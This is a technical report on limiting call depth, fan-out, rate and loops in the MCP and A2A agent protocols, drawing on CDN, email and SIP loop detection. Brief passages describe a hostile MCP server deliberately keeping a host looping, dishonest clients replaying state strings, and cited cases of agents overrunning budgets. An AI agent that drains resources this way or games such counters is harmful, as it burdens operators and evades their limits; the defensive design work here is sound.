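# Specifying, enforcing and testing interaction limits in AI agent protocols

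## Agent protocols, call trees and the kinds of limit

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result until the task ends. Many useful actions require systems outside the program, such as a company's database, a payment service or another company's agent. Agent protocols are shared message formats for reaching these systems, so one vendor's software can call another's without custom code for every pair. Two such protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025. Both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body.

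An agent may call other agents and tools to serve a request, and those agents may do the same. An interaction limit is a rule that keeps these calls from nesting too deeply, happening too often or running too long. No central operator watches the traffic between companies, so a limit takes effect only where developers have built it into their agents and servers.

### What MCP carries

MCP connects an application that runs a model, called the host, to outside tools and data. The host decides which of the model's calls go out. A tool server is a program that offers functions, such as a search for available hotel rooms, and sometimes documents and prompt templates. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a host can create many internal components called clients, each of which communicates with exactly one server. The full conversation stays with the host. A server receives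 only the context it needs and should not be able to see into other servers.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement contains a complete tool call. The client sends an HTTP request with three headers: the protocol version, the method (`tools/call`) and the name of the tool (`search`). The body uses JSON-RPC, a common format for remote calls. It repeats the method and tool name and adds the argument (a query for "otters") and a metadata field, `_meta`, with the client's name and version. The server runs the search and returns the result. A single tool call can take several requests, because the server may first need something from the user, such as a confirmation. In that case, it returns a result of type `input_required` with its questions, and the client sends the original call again with the answers.

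That announcement introduced revision 2026-07-28, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as the latest version. The main change is that MCP is now stateless. Under the previous revision, client and server opened a session with a handshake, and over HTTP the server could issue a session identifier that tied later requests to one running copy of the server. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists both the handshake and the session as removed. Every request now carries its own protocol version and client capabilities, and any copy of the server can answer it.

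A server could once count calls by attaching a counter to the session. Now either the request carries the count, or the server's operator stores it under another key, such as the caller's credential. Servers can still keep state across calls by issuing a handle, such as a basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. But a handle is poorly suited to enforcing a limit, because the model subject to the limit would also control whether the handle is returned.

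### What A2A carries

A2A is for handing work to another agent. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* distinguishes the client, which sends a request on behalf of a user or another system, from the remote agent, which does the work. A remote agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills, its addresses and the credentials it accepts. The unit of work is a task. The remote agent gives each task an identifier and moves it through a set of states until it completes, fails, or is cancelled or rejected. The output of a task is an artifact, such as a document or a block of data.

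In one of the specification's examples, a client sends the message "Book me a flight" with a message identifier and its own credential. The remote agent creates a task, sets its state to "input required" and asks where the user wants to fly from and to. The client replies with the same task identifier and the answer, San Francisco to New York. The remote agent can then continue with the booking, but the client can't tell from the exchange whether it queries one database or calls a dozen other agents.

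This omission is deliberate. The A2A Protocol specification lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles, meaning that agents work together based on declared capabilities, without sharing their plans, memory or tools. According to Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), the caller gets a card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through.

The current version is 1.0, which Ghumare says was frozen on 12 March 2026. A remote agent must still treat a request without a version header as a 0.3 request, and a sample in the project's Python library offers every interface in both versions. A chain of agents may therefore mix the two versions.

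Agents can also combine the protocols. A remote agent that receives a task over A2A may call its own tools over MCP, which makes it an MCP host. "Client", "server" and "host" are roles within one exchange, so the same program can hold all three across different exchanges. Where the role makes no difference, this report calls the other party to an exchange the "peer".

### A booking in ten calls

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to arrange a trip. The assistant calls a booking agent, which calls three supplier agents, for flights, hotels and cars. Each supplier agent calls two tools. Each of the five agents belongs to a different company.

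```
assistant
└─ call 1   booking agent           hop 1
   ├─ call 2   airline agent        hop 2
   │  ├─ call 5   seat search       hop 3
   │  └─ call 6   fare quote        hop 3
   ├─ call 3   hotel agent          hop 2
   │  ├─ call 7   room search       hop 3
   │  └─ call 8   rate quote        hop 3
   └─ call 4   car-hire agent       hop 2
      ├─ call 9   car search        hop 3
      └─ call 10  price quote       hop 3
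```

This is a call tree, meaning all the calls that follow from one user request, with each call attached to the call that caused it. It contains ten calls and has a depth of three. The traveller's request to the assistant does not count as a call. Implementers have to share this convention, since otherwise one company could count a depth of three and another a depth of four for the same tree.

They also have to agree on which messages count. The ten calls above include only those that start a new piece of work. If the hotel agent asks for a check-in date, the reply adds a message to an existing task. If the assistant checks every five seconds whether the booking has finished, each check is another network request but starts no new work.

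### Six quantities to limit

The hop count of a call is its distance from the user's request, and a depth limit is the largest hop count the parties accept. Fan-out is the number of further calls that one agent makes while serving a single call. The total is the number of calls in the whole tree. A rate limit caps the requests that one caller may make in a given period. A limit on elapsed time is usually a deadline, after which the caller no longer wants the result. A shared budget limits the combined calls, computing time or tokens that the whole tree may use. Tokens are the fragments of text by which model providers meter use.

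A tree can respect any one of these limits and still get out of hand in another respect.

| Limit on | In the booking example | A tree that keeps the limit and still runs away |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 3 | The booking agent calls 30 suppliers and each calls 20 tools: 631 calls, still three deep |
| Fan-out | 1 for the assistant, 3 for the booking agent, 2 for each supplier | Every agent below the assistant makes only three calls, but the tree goes ten deep: 29,524 calls |
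| Total calls | 10 | Ten calls each keep a large model busy for an hour |
| Rate | One call to each supplier per booking | Two agents call each other in a loop, one call every two seconds: 43,200 calls a day, all within a limit of 60 a minute |
| Elapsed time | As long as the slowest branch | The booking agent sends a thousand requests at once, well before the deadline |
| Shared budget | Whatever the ten calls use together | The airline agent spends everything, and the hotel and car-hire agents get nothing |

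Some pairs do better, such as a depth limit *d* and a fan-out limit *b*, which together cap the total at *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ calls. This cap can still be high when both limits look modest. With both at three, it is 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 calls, almost four times what the booking needs. With both at five, it is 3,905.

A cap on the total number of calls also limits depth and the number of calls each agent can make. A tree of at most ten calls cannot be more than ten deep, and no agent in it can make more than ten calls. But a cap on the total is much harder to apply than the other two limits. The booking agent can count its own outgoing calls, and the airline agent can check a hop count if the request contains one. Neither can check the total, because the airline agent has no way to find out how many calls the hotel agent has made. A shared budget has the same problem unless someone divides it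 up in advance.

### Why no company sees the whole tree

Each company can log the calls it receives and the calls it makes. Of the ten calls in the tree, the assistant's company can log one, the booking company four, each supplier three, and the operator of a single tool one, so every company's record covers less than half the tree.

MCP alone does not create this problem. If a host calls six tool servers directly and none of them calls anything else, the host has a complete record and can stop at any point. When a peer makes calls of its own, the host cannot see them.

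A2A identifiers do not let the assistant trace work past the booking agent. Each remote agent generates its own task identifiers, so those of the booking task and the airline task are unrelated. A context identifier can group several tasks, but the A2A Protocol specification advises clients not to supply their own unless they understand how the remote agent will process it. The assistant also cannot ask the airline agent directly, because a remote agent must show callers only the tasks they have permission to see. The assistant can ask the booking agent to cancel its task, with no guarantee of success, but it has no task with the airline agent to cancel.

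Trace context is a partial exception. It is a set of identifiers that each program copies from the request it receives into the requests it makes. The release-candidate notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026) project describe fixed names for these identifiers, which let a monitoring system assemble the calls from the host, through the MCP server, to whatever the server calls next, into one tree. This may work well inside a single company. For the booking, all the companies would have to copy the identifiers faithfully and send their records to the same place, and competitors have little reason to do that. A trace also only records the calls, so someone still has to act on it.

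The difficulty has begun to appear in standards work. *Agent Protocol Dimensions* (Foroughi, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), classifies agent protocols by the properties of a single exchange between two endpoints. Bounds that add up over a chain of delegation do not fit this classification. The draft treats them as properties of the whole chain and leaves open which layer of software should handle them. It is unfinished and has no official standing, but the booking example supports it on this point, since each of the ten exchanges can be acceptable on its own while the whole tree is far too large.

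### Where someone can refuse a call

An enforcement point is a component that can refuse a call that breaks a limit. There are four candidates.

The caller can decline to send the call. This is the natural place for a fan-out limit, because only the booking agent has a full count of the calls it makes for one booking. In MCP, this is the responsibility of the host, which controls the connections and enforces security policy. The weakness is that the caller enforces its own limit, so the software stuck in a loop may also be the software responsible for detecting it.

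The receiver can reject the call. In A2A, a remote agent does this by setting the task's state to "rejected", either when the task arrives or later, if it decides not to continue. A receiver has a strong interest in protecting its own capacity, but it knows only what reaches it. The airline agent cannot distinguish the thousandth call of a runaway tree from any other fare request unless the request indicates where it came from. Neither the tool call nor the flight message described above contains a hop count.

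A gateway is a separate program through which a company routes its incoming or outgoing traffic. The company can change a limit there without changing each agent. The current MCP revision requires HTTP requests to include the method and tool name in their headers, so a gateway can meter calls without reading the body. Servers reject requests whose headers don't match the body. A gateway that reads only headers could not use a hop count in the `_meta` field, which would be in the body. A gateway also cannot limit traffic that doesn't pass through it.

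The credential verifier checks whether a caller has authority to act. It may be part of the receiver or a separate service. If a credential limits how many times it may be passed on, the verifier can refuse one that has exceeded the limit, whatever the caller claims about its position in the tree. A2A requires a remote agent to authenticate every request but leaves the authorization rules to the implementer. In Foroughi's comparison, neither A2A nor MCP specifies how one agent derives its authority from another's, so companies that want this kind of enforcement have to agree on the credentials among themselves.

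### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

The keyword a specification attaches to a limit partly determines whether all implementations include it or only a few. MCP and A2A both take their keywords from RFC 2119, an IETF document that many internet standards use. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and software that fails to meet it does not conform. SHOULD allows exceptions, but only when the implementer has a valid reason in the particular case and has weighed the consequences. MAY makes a feature optional, though software with the feature and software without it must still be able to work together. MUST NOT and SHOULD NOT are the corresponding prohibitions.

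In the November 2025 text of the Model Context Protocol (2025), keywords such as "SHOULD" have their special meaning only in capitals, so a lower-case "should" is ordinary advice.

The A2A specification uses all three words in its rules on authentication and rate limits. A remote agent MUST authenticate every incoming request. It SHOULD apply rate limits to all operations and SHOULD return an appropriate error when a caller exceeds them. It MAY set different limits for different operations or classes of user. An airline agent that accepts calls without checking credentials violates the specification. An agent without a rate limit may still comply, for example because a gateway in front of it already slows callers down. A limit of a million requests a second also satisfies the wording, because the specification recommends no number.

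These words determine what a developer has to build and what a tester can count as a fault, but they don't stop any calls themselves. The choice of word matters a lot when a limit depends on every agent in a chain of calls. If a specification said that agents MAY pass on a hop count, the booking agent could leave it out and still conform. The three suppliers would then each receive a request that looked like the first call of a new tree.

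## Finding where calls can loop or multiply

To find the loops in a protocol, an auditor can list every message that may cause its receiver to send another one. The auditor then draws each message as an arrow from its sender to its receiver, and a loop is any path of arrows that returns to its starting point. Most loops are harmless, since even a question and its answer form one. For each loop, the auditor has to work out which party decides whether to repeat it and whether any party counts the repetitions. The auditor also needs to mark each message that can cause several others, because calls can multiply there.

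The list should include replies and repeated requests, which don't count as calls in the tree but can still cost a model run.

### The tool loop in MCP sampling

MCP's sampling feature lets a server use the host's model. According to Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026), the server sends a prompt and the host returns the model's response, so the server needs no key from a model provider. The host's side pays for the model call.

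The server can attach tools to the prompt. These tools exist only for that request and don't have to match any the server advertises, so a host that vets the advertised list may never have checked them. If the model requests a tool call, the server runs the tool and sends the result back with another prompt. The model may then request more tool calls.

The specification's own example, a question about the weather, goes through one full cycle:

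1. The host calls a tool on the server.
2. The server returns an `input_required` result. It contains the prompt "What's the weather like in Paris and London?" and the definition of a tool, `get_weather`.
3. The user approves the prompt, and the host passes it to the model.
4. The model asks to run `get_weather` twice, once for each city. The user approves again, and the host repeats its original tool call with the model's response attached.
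5. The server runs both lookups. It returns a second `input_required` result with the whole conversation so far, the temperatures (18°C and 15°C) and the tool definition.
6. After a third approval, the host runs the model again. The model writes a final answer, the user approves it, and the host repeats the tool call once more to deliver it.

One tool call has led to three requests from the host, two model runs, two tool executions and four approvals. If the model had requested more tools in step 6, steps 4 and 5 would have repeated. The model decides whether to request tools and the server decides whether to run them, so neither has to stop because of the other.

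The host can stop at any time. If the user declines, the host doesn't repeat the call, and the server isn't waiting for it. A host can also avoid the loop by not declaring support for tools in sampling, because servers MUST NOT send sampling requests that include tools to clients that haven't declared it.

User approval is a less reliable limit on loops than it appears. The specification recommends it with a SHOULD but does not require it. At two approvals per model run, a loop of twenty runs would need forty approvals, and few people will read the last prompt as carefully as the first.

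The total number of input tokens also rises faster than the number of rounds, because step 5 sends the whole conversation again. If each round adds *k* tokens, the total over *n* rounds is *k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2. At 500 tokens a round, that is 27,500 tokens for ten rounds and 2,525,000 for a hundred. Every sampling request must include a maximum number of tokens, which the client MUST respect, but this maximum applies to a single response and doesn't limit the number of responses.

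Calls can also multiply at step 4, because the model can request several tools in one response and each of those tools may call other agents. The host sees the tool requests in the conversation but not the calls those tools make.

### How the 2026-07-28 revision changed the loop

Under earlier revisions, a server could send requests to the client. The text only recommended that these requests relate to something the client had asked for, and a server could send them unprompted over one optional kind of connection. A background job on a server could therefore start a model run at the host without a user request, and that run would have no parent in a call tree.

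SEP-2260, an accepted Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal, closed this gap. It requires three kinds of server request to belong to an existing client request: sampling, questions to the user (which MCP calls elicitation) and requests for a list of shared file locations. Its stated benefits include simpler connections and users who can tell why a question has appeared. A GitHub scan by the proposal's author found only one implementation that would break the new rule, the author's own. The rule therefore required very little work from developers, but it also removed a loop that almost nobody had built. It doesn't limit how many sampling requests can belong to one client request.

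The 2026-07-28 revision went further and stopped servers from sending requests to clients at all. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) defines the replacement, the `input_required` exchange from the previous section. Only tool calls, resource reads and prompt requests can receive an `input_required` result.

This makes it much easier for the host to enforce a limit. Every round now begins with a request from the host, so the host can count rounds and end the loop by not sending another request.

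Repeats are harder for other parties to detect. Each one MUST carry a new request identifier, and the server that handles it doesn't need any information about the earlier attempts. To a gateway that reads only headers, the repeats look like separate calls to the same tool. A timeout on individual requests restarts with every round, so it doesn't limit the whole exchange.

The server can count rounds in `requestState`, a string it sends with its questions and the client must return unchanged. This works well if the client is honest, but a dishonest client could lower the count by sending back an older string. The specification recommends giving the string a short expiry and tying it to one user and one request, but warns that these measures don't guarantee that a client uses it only once. A server that needs this guarantee has to keep its own record.

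A host that still connects to older servers has to audit both mechanisms. The project's Python library uses the same functions to answer server questions under the old and new revisions, but its limit on rounds doesn't work for the older ones because it counts `input_required` results, which they don't have. Time limits may not help either, because SEP-2260 requires timeouts long enough for a person to respond and notes that this delay may have no upper bound.

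### Where the loop goes after sampling

The same revision deprecates sampling. New implementations SHOULD NOT adopt it, and existing ones SHOULD call a model provider directly. The feature stays in the specification for at least twelve months after the revision's release, so the project can't remove it before 28 July 2027.

A server that moves to a provider's API can still run the same tool loop outside MCP, on its own account. The loop then appears to the host as one slow tool call. The host no longer pays for the model runs, but it can no longer inspect them or stop the loop between rounds. The server's operator pays instead, and so has a stronger reason to set a limit.

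Deprecation also leaves elicitation in place, so a server can still return question after question.

### Questions that never end

A server MAY return an `input_required` result on several attempts at the same request until it has what it needs, and the final text sets no maximum. The July 2026 draft of Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* contains the same clause word for word, so the maximum was still undecided when the revision came out.

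Another rule can keep a faulty exchange going. If the client leaves out information that the server needs, the server SHOULD ask for it again rather than return an error, which would end the exchange. Suppose an airline's tool needs a passport number, and the host answers questions automatically from a profile that doesn't contain one. The host sends the name and date of birth, the server asks again, and the host sends the same two items. The host is at fault, since a client MUST prepare the requested input before it repeats the call.

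A server can also return only the `requestState` string, with no question, to indicate that it hasn't finished. The client MAY then retry immediately. Without a pause, the two programs would exchange messages as fast as the network allows. The Python library adds a short delay, but the specification doesn't require one.

The least obvious case is a question whose wording changes. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, a guide to the Python library, explains that the library ties each answer to the exact question the user saw. If the question has changed by the time the answer arrives, the library discards the answer and asks again.

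Suppose a hotel's booking tool returns the question "Book this room at 182.40 euros?" The traveller agrees, and the host repeats the call. The tool rebuilds the question from the live rate, which is now 182.55 euros. The question has changed, so the traveller's answer no longer counts. The traveller agrees to 182.55 euros, but by then the rate is 182.60. The exchange ends only if the rate stays the same between two rounds or the host stops answering. If the question includes the current time to the second, it may never match.

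The check behind this loop is sensible, because agreeing to one price doesn't mean agreeing to another, and a server shouldn't apply an old answer after its developer has rewritten the question. To avoid the loop, the guide says to build questions from the tool's arguments rather than from data that changes between calls. For the hotel, the host would pass the quoted rate as an argument, so the question would stay the same on every repeat. The tool could then refuse the booking if the rate had changed.

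Such a loop is easy to miss. The library's client answers questions through functions the developer registered, so no person has to be present, and the code that called the tool receives only the final result. In the guide's example, the function accepts every question and gives the region as "eu-west-1".

A round cap stops the loop by limiting how many times a client will answer a server's request for more input during one call. The Python client has one by default, but there are at least two ways to lose its protection.

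The guide includes sample code for developers who want to write the loop by hand so they can inspect each round. The sample repeats the call for as long as the server returns `input_required`, with no counter. The guide suggests wrapping the loop in a time limit, but a developer who copies only the sample will have no limit on rounds or time.

Calls can also loop when a client restarts the exchange. If a repeated call reaches a copy of the server that lacks the key for the `requestState` string, the server rejects it and the client must restart. A client that restarts automatically starts a new count of rounds each time, so it needs a limit on restarts as well as on rounds.

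The string's expiry cannot replace either limit. By default, the library accepts each string for ten minutes, but every round produces a new string with a new expiry, so a host that answers each round within a second can continue indefinitely.

All of these are accidents, but a hostile server could deliberately exploit the same permission to make a host keep using resources on a call that never finishes.

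### The limits that MCP recommends

The sampling specification recommends that "Clients SHOULD implement rate limiting" and that "Both parties SHOULD implement iteration limits for tool loops".

These are useful, particularly the second, because it applies to both sides and the loop ends if either sets a limit. But both are only SHOULDs, and neither includes a number. The rules for multi round-trip requests have no equivalent, so the wording on tool loops doesn't cover a server that only asks the user questions.

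"Iteration" can also mean different things. In the weather example, the host repeated its call twice and ran the model twice, while the server went through one round of tool use with two executions. A host and a server that both set a limit of ten iterations could therefore stop at different points.

The same page describes a good way for a server to stop. On the last permitted round, the server can forbid the model from using tools, which forces a final answer. The user then gets an answer based on the results so far, whereas returning only an error would waste that work. The page presents this only as something a server "might" do.

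A server that reaches its limit and stops this way can't just drop the tool requests the model has already made and ask for a summary. The specification is stricter about pairing requests with results than about ending the loop, and every tool request MUST receive a matching result before the conversation continues.

### What A2A leaves open

The A2A Protocol specification has no rule on depth, cycles or the length of a delegation chain. In addition to the rate limits described earlier, agents SHOULD set appropriate limits on message size, file size and "request complexity", a term the specification doesn't define. They SHOULD also monitor unusual patterns, such as the rapid creation of tasks.

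Under the specification, an agent that needs authorization to continue can pass the request back to its client, which may be an agent with a client of its own. The specification describes this as a chain of tasks, all waiting for authorization, and warns that credentials sent along a chain may become visible to every agent in it. It does not limit how long the chain can be.

A task may also return to the "input required" state any number of times. Suppose the hotel agent asks for a check-in date, and the booking agent replies that the date is in the original request. If the original request contained no date, the hotel agent will ask again. Two language models can continue this exchange for a long time, with each answer polite and reasonable.

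All of these messages belong to one task, which counts as a single call under the convention in the previous section. Limits on depth, fan-out and total calls therefore won't stop the exchange, but a round cap or a deadline will. The same is true of repeated questions in MCP.

### A cycle of three agents

A delegation cycle can arise even when each agent's decision is sensible. Suppose a traveller wants a hotel near a conference. The booking agent passes the request to a hotel agent, which finds no free rooms. The hotel agent tries a package agent, which sells flights and rooms together. The package agent has flights but needs a room, so it calls the booking agent.

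```
call 1   assistant       → booking agent    task B-1
call 2   booking agent   → hotel agent      task H-1
call 3   hotel agent     → package agent    task P-1
call 4   package agent   → booking agent    task B-2
call 5   booking agent   → hotel agent      task H-2
```

Call 4 brings the request back to the booking agent, where it started, but the agent is unlikely to recognize it. Each new task gets its own identifier, so B-2 has no visible link to B-1. The message identifier is also new, because the package agent created it. The specification suggests using message identifiers to detect duplicates, but this works only when a client sends the same message twice. The credential belongs to the package agent, and the booking agent has not dealt with that company before on this trip. The text may also differ, because two language models have rewritten the request.

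A reliable check for loops needs information that travels with the request, such as a hop count. If the booking agent only compared each new request with the tasks it already has open, it would sometimes refuse a legitimate customer, because several travellers may want a room near the same conference.

By default, an A2A client waits until the task it started finishes or needs input. In this cycle, B-1 is waiting for H-1, which is waiting for P-1, which is waiting for B-2. None of them can finish before the one it is waiting for. If each agent takes two seconds to delegate, the cycle makes 1,800 calls in an hour, and all of those tasks are still open. The cycle goes on until a timeout expires, a program runs out of resources or one of the models detects the problem and declines to continue.

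Each agent receives only ten calls a minute, so rate limits don't catch this cycle, just as they missed the two-agent loop in the previous section.

Rate limits are much better at containing a cycle that branches. Suppose the package agent asks the booking agent for two rooms each time, as separate tasks. Each lap then has twice as many calls as the one before, and the calls add up to 4,092 after ten laps, or one minute. If the booking agent accepted at most 60 calls a minute from any one caller, it would begin refusing calls in the fifth lap, after about half a minute.

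### Signs of loops in practice

The Python guide's warning about changing questions is good evidence that an ordinary programming choice can cause a loop, but it includes no count of the servers that have made this mistake.

A 2026 catalogue lists 63 cases in which AI agents overran their budgets. This is more direct evidence that agents can run out of control, but calculating a failure rate would also require a count of the runs that ended normally. An overrun may not involve a loop, since a few expensive calls can exhaust a budget.

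At least one vendor, Solace, protects against recursive calls between agents in its Agent Mesh product. Solace's *Agent-to-Agent Protocol* documents a `callDepth` field, which the delegating agent sets to record how deep the chain has become. Each agent has a limit on this depth. But A2A doesn't define the field, and its specification recommends that agents ignore fields they don't recognize. If a cycle passes through another vendor's agent, that agent may drop the count.

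## Counting hops, recording the path and limiting fan-out

With a hop count, an agent can check how far a call is from the user's request before it spends anything on that call. Neither MCP nor A2A defines a field for this number, so companies that want one have to agree on how to use it. The following rules would work in both protocols:

1. The host that takes the user's request writes a hop count of 1 into every call it makes for that request.
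2. The receiver of a call compares the count with its own depth limit. If the count is higher, the receiver refuses the call before it runs a model or a tool.
3. If the receiver accepts the call, it stores the count with the task.
4. Each call that it makes for the task carries the stored count plus one. It doesn't send a call whose count would exceed its own limit, because the other side may not check.
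5. A repeat of a call carries the same count as the original. This covers retries and MCP calls that the host sends again with a user's answers.

Ordinary program code should do the counting, since a language model might forget the number or change it.

With a limit of three everywhere, the whole booking tree can run. If the hotel company chose a limit of two, its agent could accept the request at hop 2 but couldn't search for rooms, while the flight and car-hire branches would continue.

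A refusal should give a machine-readable reason. A2A's "rejected" state isn't specific enough, because agents also use it for other refusals, such as missing permissions. In MCP, the server can return an error code. The current revision of Model Context Protocol leaves codes -32000 to -32019 to implementers and reserves -32020 to -32099 for the specification. Until the specification assigns a code to this case, vendors may choose different ones, so the error should also contain the count and the limit. The caller can then tell that repeating the call won't help.

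A missing count is the hardest case because the receiver can't tell whether the caller is an older host with a new request from a user or an agent deep in a tree that has dropped the number. Refusing all such calls shuts out every client that doesn't yet support the field, but treating them as hop 1 can let a loop continue. In the three-agent cycle from the previous section, a package agent that drops the count would make the booking agent start again from 1 on every lap.

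The receiver could assume a higher hop number for unmarked calls. Suppose the depth limit is five and the booking agent treats an unmarked call as hop 4. The hotel agent then receives hop 5 and can't call the package agent, so the loop ends. But when an older assistant asks for a trip, the suppliers are also at hop 5 and can't call their tools, so the booking fails. If the booking agent assumes hop 3 instead, the booking succeeds but the loop continues. No assumed number can stop the loop and still allow the booking, because both need two more hops after the booking agent. It is more practical to treat unmarked calls as hop 1 and give the callers that send them a lower rate limit.

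### Whether a tool call is a hop

The booking tree is three levels deep only if tool calls count. Leaving them out is defensible, because many tools only look something up in a database and make no further calls.

The caller can't tell whether a tool will call another agent. The hotel agent's room search may be a simple lookup, or it may pass the question to another company's agent. Tool calls should therefore count as hops. Otherwise, three MCP servers that called one another in a circle would never raise the hop count. For the booking, this only means setting the limit to three instead of two.

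### Recording the path

A hop count ends the three-agent cycle only when the limit is reached. With a limit of 100, the agents make 100 calls, which takes more than three minutes at two seconds per call. A path record is carried with the request and lists the parties it has passed through. It can end the cycle sooner, because an agent can check the list for its own name.

Content delivery networks (CDNs), which serve websites from computers close to the visitor, use this method. A website may use several CDNs, and a mistake in their settings can send a request back and forth between them forever. Ludin, Nottingham and Sullivan (2019), in *Loop Detection in Content Delivery Networks (CDNs)*, define a header called `CDN-Loop`, to which each CDN adds its own identifier:

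```
CDN-Loop: foo123.foocdn.example, barcdn.example
```

If a request with this header arrives at the first CDN, its servers can recognize their own entry and stop the loop. An equivalent field for agents would look like this in the cycle:

```
call 1   assistant     → booking agent   path: assistant
call 2   booking agent → hotel agent     path: assistant, booking
call 3   hotel agent   → package agent   path: assistant, booking, hotel
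call 4   package agent → booking agent   path: assistant, booking, hotel, package
```

The booking agent finds its own name in call 4 and refuses. The package agent then has to report that it has no room.

Email servers also keep a path record, but they mostly use it as a counter. Each server adds a `Received` line to the message, and many servers refuse a message with too many of these lines. Klensin (2008), in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, calls this method effective "although rarely optimal" and recommends a threshold of at least 100 `Received` lines. A lower threshold can block legitimate mail. Bernstein, who wrote the mail server qmail, reports that some legitimate messages have 20 or more `Received` lines, while administrators typically set the older server sendmail to refuse anything above 25.

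Hop counting can also cause a server to reject a message that has already left a loop. Youngman (2007), in *More intelligent mail loop detection*, describes messages that had picked up many header lines from a single faulty server. They had left that loop by the time they reached Youngman's own server, which bounced them anyway. Youngman asked for servers to check whether they had received a message before, which a path record makes possible.

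An agent that finds its own name in the path hasn't necessarily found a loop, though. Suppose the package agent does have a room and calls the booking agent to add a hire car. The request has returned to the booking agent, but for a different task.

The Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), which sets up internet phone calls, can distinguish these cases. SIP requests travel through servers called proxies, and each proxy adds an entry to a path record. *Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies* (Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008) suggests that the entry include a hash, a short value computed from everything that determines where the request goes next. If the request comes back and the hash is the same, it has looped, and the proxy must refuse it. If the hash is different, the request is a "spiral" and can continue.

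A hash would be less reliable for agents, because a language model may reword the request each time around the loop. The booking agent would then mistake a loop for a spiral. It could instead compute the hash from structured data, such as the type of service, the city and the dates. A simpler method is to let a request return once and refuse it the next time.

A path record fails if one party removes it. If the hotel agent sent call 3 without the list, call 4 would name only the package agent, and the booking agent would accept it. Email has this problem too. Cisco's documentation for its email appliance lists removal of the `Received` header as a common cause of runaway loops. The appliance stops a message that has 100 of these headers, but a looping message may never reach that many if another server keeps deleting them.

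Companies have a commercial reason to remove the list. From the list in call 4, the booking company can learn which package seller its hotel supplier uses, and the package seller can learn where the customer came from. `CDN-Loop` allows pseudonyms, which solve most of this problem. A company only has to recognize its own entry, so it can use a random string that means nothing to anyone else. But pseudonyms don't prevent forgery. Ludin and colleagues warn that any client can write the header, so its contents can't be trusted.

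### Why a depth limit of 70 didn't protect SIP

A path record, like a depth limit, doesn't stop a call tree from growing wide. If every agent makes ten calls and the depth limit is three, one request can cause 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 calls, even if no agent appears twice on any path.

SIP already had a depth limit when its engineers ran into a similar problem. The sender of a request sets a number called Max-Forwards, with a recommended value of 70. Each proxy subtracts one, and a proxy that receives a request with the number at zero rejects it with error 483, "Too Many Hops". Agents could also count down, which would let a host allow less depth for a simple question than for a long research job. Each receiver would have to cap the number at its own maximum.

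A SIP proxy can also fork a request, forwarding copies to several addresses, for example to ring a desk phone and a mobile at the same time. Sparks and colleagues describe an attack that uses two proxies with two accounts on each. The attacker sets every account to forward its calls to both accounts on the other proxy. The number of requests doubles at each hop, and by the time Max-Forwards runs out, the total has reached 2⁷¹ − 1.

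Engineers tried a version of this attack at a SIP testing event. All the proxies limited Max-Forwards to 20, but they still began to flood each other after a handful of messages. The engineers let the test run for several hours and estimated that it would have taken just under ten days to finish, or three trillion years with a limit of 70. A few proxies rebooted during the test and rejoined the attack when they came back, so restarting one machine at a time might not have ended it.

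A lower Max-Forwards would have made the attack much smaller, but Sparks and colleagues rejected that change because requests in existing networks might no longer reach their destinations. Instead, they required every proxy to check for loops before it forks a request. A proxy that forwards to a single address may skip the check, because it doesn't multiply requests. If both proxies check, the attack with four accounts ends after 14 messages.

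An attacker with more accounts can still build long paths on which no account appears twice. If five accounts each forward to all five, the proxies send 325 requests before the loop checks stop them, and with ten accounts each forwarding to all ten, they send 9,864,100.

### Dividing an allowance among branches

To contain this version of the attack, Sparks and colleagues added Max-Breadth, a limit on how many branches of a request can be open at once. They recommend a starting value of 60. A proxy that forwards a request to two addresses has to divide its allowance between them, for example 30 and 30. If the allowance is too small for all the branches, the proxy can try them one after another or refuse the request with error 440. When a branch finishes, the proxy can reuse that branch's share.

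A proxy must add a Max-Breadth value if it receives none, and it must replace any value above its own maximum.

In the booking example, an allowance of 6 is enough for everything to run in parallel. The assistant passes all 6 to the booking agent, which gives 2 to each supplier, and each supplier can call both of its tools at once. With an allowance of 4, the booking agent could give 2 to the airline agent and 1 each to the hotel and car-hire agents. Those two agents would then have to call their tools one after the other, but the tree would still contain ten calls.

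The allowance matters more for the tree of 1,110 calls. Starting with 60, the assistant gives 6 to each of its ten agents. Each of those agents can have six calls open, and every agent below them can have one. At most 10 + 60 + 60 = 130 calls are open at any moment. All 1,110 calls still happen, but if each call at the lowest level takes a second and nothing else takes any time, the tree finishes in about 20 seconds instead of one.

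This delay is the main benefit of Max-Breadth, because it gives operators time to notice an attack and intervene. Sparks and colleagues also considered a stricter version, in which a proxy can't reuse a branch's share after that branch finishes. That would also have limited total traffic, but they expected it to break existing deployments.

Agents would probably benefit less from Max-Breadth than SIP does. A SIP proxy must not start new branches once someone answers the call, so trying the phones in turn can reduce the number of requests. The booking agent needs an answer from all three suppliers, so it has to contact every one even if it contacts them in turn.

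The strict rules also apply only to proxies, which forward someone else's request. For software that receives one request and sends new ones of its own, Sparks and colleagues only advise designers to consider carrying the allowance over to the new requests. AI agents work the second way, so an agent protocol would need a firmer rule than SIP's.

A program that starts all of its agents itself can limit them more easily, by counting them. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* lists three default limits for such a program: a depth of five, five active children per agent session, and eight sub-agents running at once overall. The first two alone would allow 3,905 active sub-agents, calculated as in the first section. Separate companies have nowhere to keep an overall count, so the closest substitute is a divided allowance.

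### The hop count in Solace Agent Mesh

Solace's `callDepth` field, from the previous section, follows most of the rules above, but it counts only calls between agents. Tool calls use a separate method. Solace puts the field in properties next to the message, so software can read it without opening the message.

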